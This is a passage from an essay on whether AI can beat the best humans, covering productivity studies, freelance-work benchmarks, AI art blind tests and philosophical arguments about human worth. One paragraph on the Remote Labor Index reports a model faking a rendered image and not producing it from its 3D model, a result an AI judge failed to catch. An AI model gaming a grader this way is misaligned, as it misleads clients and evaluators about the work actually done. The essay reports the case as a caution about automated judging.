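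The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise. Developers also didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Reverts could have stayed level or fallen partly because fewer people were checking the changes. A program can also become harder to maintain for years without anyone undoing a particular change. He and colleagues say their checks are evidence that developers didn't game the target, but don't show what the added code is worth. They also regard the gains as an upper bound for other companies, since this one was keen on AI and set no limit on its use.

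In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether the extra code reached users. They studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

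| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, an assumption made here only to keep the example simple, the output of a stage is

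$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is what arrives from the stage before and $L$ is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling $X$ raises $Y$ by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by no more than 26%, unless people put in more effort or AI takes over some of that as well.

The number of releases is an imperfect measure, since a developer who puts twice as much into each release would show no increase. Demirer and colleagues therefore also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had gone up, sharply in two of them, but total use of apps in their first three months had not increased in any. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need time to discover and adopt them, and the data can't show which. The study also excludes software that companies write for themselves.

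Both studies are about people working with AI, so neither tests whether AI could do the whole job. They show that a large gain in the most clearly scored part of a job can produce a much smaller gain in what the job is meant to achieve. The data end in spring 2026, before the models that did best on the Remote Labor Index came out.

### Why a laboratory result may not replace workers

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, described his three layers in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on 9 July 2026. He argued that nothing an AI company achieves in a laboratory can suddenly put everyone out of work.

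In his account, a technology affects the economy in four stages. Developers improve the methods, companies build products on them, some people start using the products, and finally organisations change how they work. The last stage takes decades and depends more on employers, workers and lawmakers than on AI companies. When electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and left everything else as it was, which didn't work. They took 40 years to learn to rearrange the factory around the assembly line, with power wherever a machine needed it.

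He also thinks that benchmarks don't show whether an agent is reliable enough to use in practice. An agent that is right 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could hand those over. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task, so somebody would have to check everything. Narayanan's team measured consistency and other kinds of reliability in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. For now, he says, an agent can be any two of general-purpose, automated and trusted with high stakes, but not all three.

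Other limits come from outside the AI itself. Trials of a new medicine can take 10 to 15 years, however quickly an AI designs it. Regulations forbid AI from doing some work, and much professional knowledge has never been written down. As AI takes over the tasks that a computer can verify, Narayanan expects people to spend more time deciding what to do and judging the results. He compares them to crane operators, who control a machine that does the lifting.

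His examples from the labour market are less convincing than the rest. Employment of radiologists has grown, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would soon be nearly extinct. The number of translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI was already close to human quality nearly ten years ago. These cases are good evidence that a high score by AI doesn't automatically eliminate an occupation. But cheaper translation also increases demand for translation, so the number of translators can hold steady while machines do a growing share of the work. The cases also don't show what would happen if AI could do every part of the job.

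Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy over a couple of decades. His argument applies only if there is no sudden break, for example from AI that rapidly improves itself. Since it is mostly about how fast organisations change, he could be right even if AI soon matched people at every contest.

### Turning work into scored tasks

The obvious reply is that people can find ways to score work that has no score yet. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, from 2025, used tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared AI and human work without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came close to human quality in nearly all sectors, though models did less well where the work depended on relationships or unstated wishes. By November 2026, developers were also scoring models on legal assignments, financial analysis and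 long consulting projects, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

One of these tests measures the consistency that Narayanan found missing. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of an analyst benchmark's questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard for it, its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91%, since $0.91^5 \approx 0.62$. A client who needs every figure to be right would still have to check its answers, but developers can now train and select models for this consistency.

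The Remote Labor Index is the best example, because it turns messy commissions into a contest, and AI's score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all current remote work without training for those particular tasks would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and helped create the index, expects people working with AI to do best at first. But he told Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, that "as with chess it will eventually be more efficient to use AIs alone".

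One difficulty with the comparison to chess is that a computer can recognize checkmate almost instantly, whereas each judge on the index needs about 11 minutes per project. A training run with a million attempts would take a single judge 190,000 hours, or 95 working years. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the judges with an AI, which it adjusted until the AI agreed with people about older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while people gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. GPT-5.5 had faked one picture of a redesigned bathroom with an image generator instead of making it from its 3D model, and a judge could find that out only by opening the 3D model. Training against such an AI judge would reward models for cheating.

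The index isn't quite the kind of contest the thesis describes, either. Careful judges can differ on whether a reasonable client would accept a piece of work, and the standard is one experienced freelancer's work, not the best anyone could do. Still, scores rose quickly even though most of the projects had no easy, exact check. Skills that models learned elsewhere must have carried over, which supports the case for general ability.

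Narayanan distinguished verifiable from unverifiable work partly because he thought language models were nowhere close to the great leaps of scientific creativity. That autumn's proofs make this look too pessimistic for mathematics, but they don't contradict his distinction, because mathematics is verifiable. The freelance scores are a more serious problem for the distinction, because nobody can fully verify that an advertisement is good.

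### Evidence that would favour each side

The number of people in an occupation is a poor test, as the example of the translators shows. A better measure would be how much paid work reaches customers without anyone specifying, correcting or approving it.

If Narayanan is right, clients will keep paying people in the same fields even after AI passes 90% of the index's projects, but the money will shift from making things to specifying and checking them. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This fits his view, though clients with bigger projects may just be more likely to ask for AI. If the reply is right, prices and human hours should fall first in the fields where AI passes most often. Releases should also start to catch up with commits, and Epoch AI should run out of tasks that only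 its staff can do.

A harder version of the index would distinguish between the two views more directly. It could follow a freelancer's projects for six months, in the order they arrived, and give one AI system each client's first message instead of a finished brief. The AI would have to ask what the client wanted, deliver a draft, handle changes of mind and fix whatever broke later. The clients would judge the work without knowing who had done it. High scores would be strong evidence against the idea that deciding and delivering are hard to automate. If AI scores stalled on this version while approaching 100% on the existing index, Narayanan would be right about which parts of a job are hard to automate.

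## Human activities that have no agreed score

People may not agree on what counts as success for a song or a story, whereas a client can at least accept or reject a freelancer's work. In his 2024 talk, Aaronson illustrated this problem with his daughter Lily, who was 11 and enjoyed writing fantasy stories. GPT could write such stories too, perhaps technically better ones, and he wondered whether hers would ever overtake AI's best. The answer depends on what makes one story better than another, and he thought the difficulty was more fundamental than the lack of an objective judge.

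### The Beatles and the standards for judging music

Aaronson asked whether an AI could compose as well as the Beatles. He thought they were good because they had both broad ideas about where the music of the 1960s should go and the technical skill to carry those ideas out. If an AI studied all their records and then wrote 5,000 new songs in the manner of "Yesterday" and "Hey Jude", he expected most people to say that it had matched only the technical skill. They would ask whether it would have chosen to write "A Day in the Life" when nobody had written anything like it.

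In Aaronson's account, by about 1967 the Beatles were aiming at qualities that no musician had quite aimed at before, and their audience came to value those qualities too. People now judge music by standards the Beatles helped to set, as they judge plays by standards Shakespeare helped to set. Even if an AI did something comparable, listeners might not notice.

To make the difference precise, let $U_t(w)$ be how much the public likes a work $w$ at time $t$. A skilled imitator looks for

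$$\max_w U_t(w)$$

while the Beatles also changed $U$ itself. Suppose listeners give a strange new song 4 out of 10 when it comes out and 9 ten years later, after they have got used to the music it inspired. A skilful imitation of an older hit gets 7 on release and 6 ten years later. A contest on the day of release picks the imitation, and an AI that trains on such votes learns to write more songs like it.

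Somebody could score influence instead, for instance by counting how many musicians borrow from a song over the next twenty years. But each result would take twenty years, so the contest would offer far too little practice for the thesis to cover it. Influence also depends partly on luck. Aaronson suggested that professional theatre may have created an opening for somebody like Shakespeare, who happened to be the first person with the talent to fill it. Bill Benzon, a commenter, added that Shakespeare was also lucky that German intellectuals put him at the centre of the national literary canon they began to assemble some two centuries later.

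Another commenter, Scott P., pointed out that programs have composed in the style of Bach or Mozart since the 1980s without coming to dominate music. Aaronson thought their music might still sound formulaic. Alternatively, it might be indistinguishable from the composers' own work, and people revere the composers for creating a style and don't care about more examples of it. A blind listening test could distinguish between these explanations.

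Nick Drozd objected that hardly any human artists find a new voice either. This is a good reply to the claim that AI is less creative than people in general, but it matters less here because the thesis compares AI with the best humans. The Beatles are a reasonable choice for the best in pop music.

### Why an endless supply may be worth less

Aaronson noticed that he never wanted to frame the poems and pictures he made with AI, however good they were. He could refresh the browser and get a thousand others on the same subject that were just as good on average. He also saw little reason to show them to friends, who could make their own, unless he wanted to show off his prompt.

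He built an argument about genius on this observation. To change what people value, an artist has to get them to follow one direction out of many. People can easily look at the other directions an AI artist might have taken, so they have no particular reason to follow the one it took. If someone promotes one of the AI's works above the rest, that person may get the credit for the important decision. A human artist, by contrast, has time for only a few works and changes while making them, so publishing a book commits its author to it in a way that an AI is never committed to anything it produces.

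Leitch and Chen make a similar argument about pictures in *Unlimited Editions* (2025). They use Kate Compton's term "Bach faucet" for a system that produces endless work in a style people used to value, and they argue that the endless supply makes the work worthless.

Aaronson admitted that this was "completely unfair" to AI. If everybody agreed not to look at the 10,000 other things the machine could have made, it could influence a culture just as human geniuses have. He was predicting how people's intuitions would develop, and he did not say that the AI's works would be worse. Photographers often take hundreds of pictures and exhibit one, and nobody thinks less of that picture. But unlike visitors to an exhibition, users of a public model can ask for another picture.

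Aaronson also limited the claim to AI as people use it now. A company could release one album by a model and then delete the model's weights. If he is right about why people value human work, listeners should value that album more than the same music from a model that is still running.

Mateus Araújo, a commenter, accepted that the argument works for artists but asked what it offered everyone else, and whether Aaronson would give up research to become a writer. This is a serious gap in the argument, because most people who use a theorem want to know whether it is true and don't care how many others its author could have proved.

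### The no-cloning theorem

The scarcity argument would be weaker if somebody could copy people and run them again too. Aaronson speculated that physics might rule this out. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics shows that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Two quantum states have an overlap $s$ between 0 (perfectly distinguishable) and 1 (identical). If a device made a second copy of each, the overlap between the two pairs would be $s^2$. But quantum processes of this kind leave overlaps unchanged, so

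$$s = s^2$$

which holds only if $s$ is 0 or 1. A device that can copy one state will therefore fail on any state that partly resembles it.

Whether this matters for people depends on what makes somebody the same person. If identity depends only on which neurons fire and how they connect, a scan could record it as ordinary information, which anyone can copy. If it depends on details down to the molecules, a perfect copy is impossible. Aaronson did not claim to know which is true.

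Several of his readers objected to the idea. John K Clark wrote that a person's quantum state changes trillions of times a second, so even a sip of coffee would make the drinker a different person. A commenter called Signer said that nobody had ever cared about the exact state, and that a mind uploaded to a computer would also have an uncopyable quantum state. Stam Nicolis raised the example of identical twins, but this objection is weaker because twins share their genes, not their brain states.

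Aaronson answered Clark that identity would lie in the unclonable details of one fragile physical system as it changes, not in any particular state. Similarly, a Stradivarius remains the same violin after a scratch, even if nobody can make another. He also distinguished brains from digital computers, in which engineers can cleanly separate the computation from hardware noise. Nobody knows how to do that for a brain, or whether it is possible. But he joked that his hypothesis was "lying bloodied on the ground" after the comments, and conceded that observation could refute it but never prove it.

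The argument about art doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Songs are scarce simply because nobody can rerun a songwriter today, whether or not physics allows it in principle.

### Penrose and the consistency of mathematics

Roger Penrose's argument, which seemed to Aaronson to conflict with the thesis, starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system $F$ consists of axioms and rules from which a computer could generate theorems one after another. For any such system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a statement $G$ that amounts to "$F$ cannot prove $G$". If $F$ did prove $G$, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts $G$. A consistent system therefore cannot prove $G$, and that makes $G$ true. Gödel also showed that a consistent $F$ can't prove its own consistency:

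$$F \nvdash \mathrm{Con}(F)$$

Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is a computation and so equivalent to some system $F$. According to Penrose, the mathematician can see that the axioms of $F$ are true, that $F$ is therefore consistent, and that $G$ must be true. But $F$ can't prove $G$, so the mathematician's reasoning goes beyond $F$. The same argument works for every $F$, so Penrose concludes that human understanding isn't a computation.

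The usual objection is that Gödel's proof establishes only that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and $F$ itself can prove that much. Penrose's argument requires people to know that $F$ is consistent. If human reasoning were an enormous program, perhaps nobody could tell whether it was consistent. Even experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege believed in his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902.

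Aaronson's own objection was that nobody can grade this kind of seeing. Suppose the judges of a contest gave people and machines a hundred formal systems and asked which ones are consistent. If a system is inconsistent, a search through all possible proofs will eventually find the contradiction. If it is consistent, the search never ends. Any proof of consistency must use assumptions from outside the system, which a sceptic may also doubt, so the judges could be certain only about the inconsistent systems.

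Finding contradictions is ordinary theorem-proving, which AI now does very well. The proofs of autumn 2026 give no sign that insight into consistency lets people prove theorems that machines can't.

### What happens when judges vote

Art becomes a contest when people vote on it. Counting the votes is objective even though they record opinions, but a different jury may choose a different winner. If 60% of the public prefers picture A to picture B, a randomly chosen jury of five will choose A about 68% of the time, and a jury of 101 about 98% of the time. A large vote is therefore close to objective in the sense of the thesis, though only for the public it was drawn from and at the time it was held.

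The largest blind test of pictures began on the blog Astral Codex Ten in autumn 2024. It showed readers 24 well-regarded human works and 26 AI-generated pictures and asked them which were which. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of all 11,123 participants. The median participant got 60% right, against 50% for guessing, and the two pictures most often named as favourites were both by AI. Among participants with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those with the highest opinion. Choosing at random would give 52%, the share of the pictures that were by AI.

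People who make AI art submitted the test's AI pictures and presumably chose their best, which favored AI. The test therefore measured AI together with human selection, and on Aaronson's argument, some of the credit should go to the people who chose the pictures.

Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery on poetry. The 230 participants rated ten poems, five by humans and five by AI, on fourteen qualities and then guessed who had written each. They rated the AI poems higher.

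Results for fiction depend much more on who is judging. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 blind comparisons between human and AI passages. Some readers had trained in creative writing for a master of fine arts (MFA) degree, and the others were college-educated general readers. The table covers AI models given only instructions and examples in a prompt. An odds ratio above 1 means that readers preferred the AI text, and one below 1 means that they preferred the human text. Agreement runs from 0, no better than chance, to 1.

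| | 28 MFA-trained readers | 516 general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, faithfulness to an author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Odds ratio, quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Agreement on style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Agreement on quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. The general readers had no clear preference on style, but chose the AI text for quality in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. The organiser of such a contest could therefore determine the winner by choosing the judges. If both answers were equally common, an agreement of 0.41 would mean that two trained readers made the same choice about 70% of the time. For two general readers, the figure would be 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

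AI also overcame the experts' preference for human writing. As the study's title indicates, readers preferred the AI's output to expert human writers' work when the AI had trained on copyrighted books. Writing in an established author's style is the kind of skill Aaronson expected AI to master, because the target is known and the author's books provide examples.

None of these experiments settles whether AI matches the best human artists, because nobody asked today's greatest poets or painters to compete. They also can't test the scarcity argument, which is about what people feel about a work once they know they can have a thousand more like it. But they make it less likely that people leave AI pictures off their walls just because the pictures look worse.

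### The same work with a different label

Researchers test whether people care about the source itself by showing everyone the same work and changing only what they say about its author. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 such experiments on creative writing, with 27,491 participants. The texts came from ChatGPT, and people rated a text lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped a person write it. Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, puts the average drop at 6.2%, which would take a rating of 5 down to about 4.7. It is an open question whether the penalty will last as people get used to such writing. Raj points out in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the experiments don't measure how good AI's writing is, since the text never changed.

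This supports Aaronson's prediction that people will treat AI unfairly, but not necessarily his explanation. The penalty arose because the text seemed less authentic. A reader may mark down an AI's poem about grief because nobody felt the grief, even if the AI had written only that one poem. The penalty for AI assistance also fits poorly with his idea that people will credit whoever chooses among the machine's works. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found the same bias against pictures, even when AI had only assisted a human artist.

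The economist Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel tested scarcity more directly by having people bid for art prints. Imas reports in *What will be scarce?* that a human-made print was worth 44% more when it was the only copy than when there were many, while an AI-generated print was worth only 21% more. He concludes that people see AI work as reproducible, however few copies exist.

This is the best evidence for the scarcity argument, but it varies the number of copies of one picture, while Aaronson was more concerned with the number of *different* pictures the same machine could produce. The result also counts against the claim that endless supply makes AI's output worthless, because people paid more for an AI print when nobody else could have it.

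People's statements about what they would pay are less reliable. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, checked such statements against behaviour. They gave 654 people the same short story, labelled as human or AI-generated, and measured how much money and work people would give to finish reading it. The AI label lowered people's assessments of the story, but it did not make them pay less or spend less time reading. Afterwards, almost 40% still said they would have paid less for the story if an AI had written it.

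The two experiments on money may have had different results because people buy stories and prints for different reasons. Somebody who wants to know how a story ends gets the same ending from any copy, whoever wrote it. Part of the pleasure of owning a print is that other people can't have it. If so, scarcity will protect painters better than thriller writers.

A preference for human-made art can protect human artists only if buyers know who made the work. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images in which people valued human art more when they saw it next to art labelled as AI-made. Yet in a pretest, participants generally couldn't tell the two apart, even when they felt sure they could.

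When people guess, they tend to assume that a person made whatever they like. In the picture test, participants judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when everyone else judged the same pictures. The pattern was equally strong for AI-made favourites. At least a third of even those who disliked AI art most had picked an AI-made favourite that they believed a person had made. Without reliable labels, AI pictures therefore get much of the goodwill that people mean for human artists. Live performance avoids this problem because the audience can see who is playing.

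### Whether performance is the right measure

Adam Mastroianni's essay *Infinite midwit*, published in Experimental History, explains AI's weakness at writing by distinguishing two kinds of intelligence. Objective intelligence solves problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers, such as finding the cube root of 38,126. Subjective intelligence deals with vague questions, such as how to live a good life, where nobody can be sure when the problem is solved. Mastroianni, a psychologist, argues that any test with right answers measures only the objective kind. This is his reply to the many psychologists who infer a single general intelligence from the finding that people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others.

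Aaronson thinks good writing must be grammatical and also make the reader feel something. AI gets the grammar right, but its prose leaves him feeling nothing, and whenever he asks leading models to write one of his posts, he finds the result poor. He expects this to continue because developers can't reduce an error that they can't measure. The same reasoning explains why verifiable rewards work so well in mathematics, where errors can be measured.

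The fiction experiment partly supports Mastroianni, because the MFA-trained readers also preferred human writing without knowing which it was. But they agreed with each other far more than chance would predict, so they shared some standard, and developers can train models on whatever judges agree about. Mastroianni also knew which posts were by AI, and that knowledge alone lowers people's ratings. His test is also unusually hard, because no other person writes exactly like him either.

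The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to using performance as the measure at all. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recounts asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She thinks people who use "superhuman" this way stop noticing most of what they value about being human, and come to see themselves as slower versions of their tools.

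Vallor's argument partly relies on the premise that AI has no inner experience, which no contest can test. But her main point doesn't depend on that premise, because even if a chess program were conscious, beating everyone at chess wouldn't make it more than human. Her argument doesn't contradict the thesis, but it is a good reason to say "superhuman at Go" rather than just "superhuman".

### If AI does everything better

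Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, imagines a future in which AI goes well and does everything better than people do. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, he asks whether human lives would then lose something irreplaceable.

Lederman first considers discovery. Nobody can be first to the South Pole again, and if machines make all the remaining discoveries, people can't build their lives around making them. But if it turned out that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, because he still saved all those people. Lederman concludes that a discovery's value lies in what it brings about, including the joy and understanding it gives.

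Losing the chance to be useful seems worse to him, because meeting other people's needs is good in itself. But most work is unpleasant for most people, and he thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease because nobody would be left to rescue. People would still have love, friendship and art. They could also take on what he calls artificial projects, an idea from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who wrote of "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Examples include running marathons and playing chess, which is more popular than ever even though no one can beat the machines.

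Jason Polak replied in the comments that most people couldn't find real meaning in games. He also thought the comparison with sport was flawed, because spectators want to see a human jump, whereas people value intellectual work for the finished product. This is a good objection for mathematics, where people who use a theorem need only the theorem. Chess is a counterexample, since people follow human championships even though engines play better. Lederman answered that people might come to value human performance in other kinds of thinking too.

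A more radical reply is that human worth never depended on being better than anything else. Barney, commenting on Aaronson's talk, made this point. Aaronson had asked whether anything about people would still be special and what people would still be for, and Barney saw no reason why the answer to the second question should depend on the answer to the first. Hardly anyone spends their life extending the limits of what is possible, and the world's strongest man isn't upset that some animals and machines are stronger. Bill Benzon quoted a 1990 passage in which he and David Hays wrote that people find it hard to call themselves important without giving a reason, and that technology will eventually invalidate any reason they give.

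Aaronson has since moved towards this view. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, his remarks to students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he agreed that something would be lost if nobody needed him or his colleagues to find new scientific truths. But he suggested that, since most people already find meaning in family, community, food and music, the rest of us "should just get over ourselves".

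That is harder for people who grew up believing that achievement matters most. Lederman agrees that a world without necessary work could be much better than this one, but he still expects to grieve for what it replaces. He compares the loss to the decline of the dialects in Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his wife's family lives. The dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts, from a time when people there depended on chestnuts for food. Young people don't speak them, and even the old people who miss them don't want to go back to being hungry.
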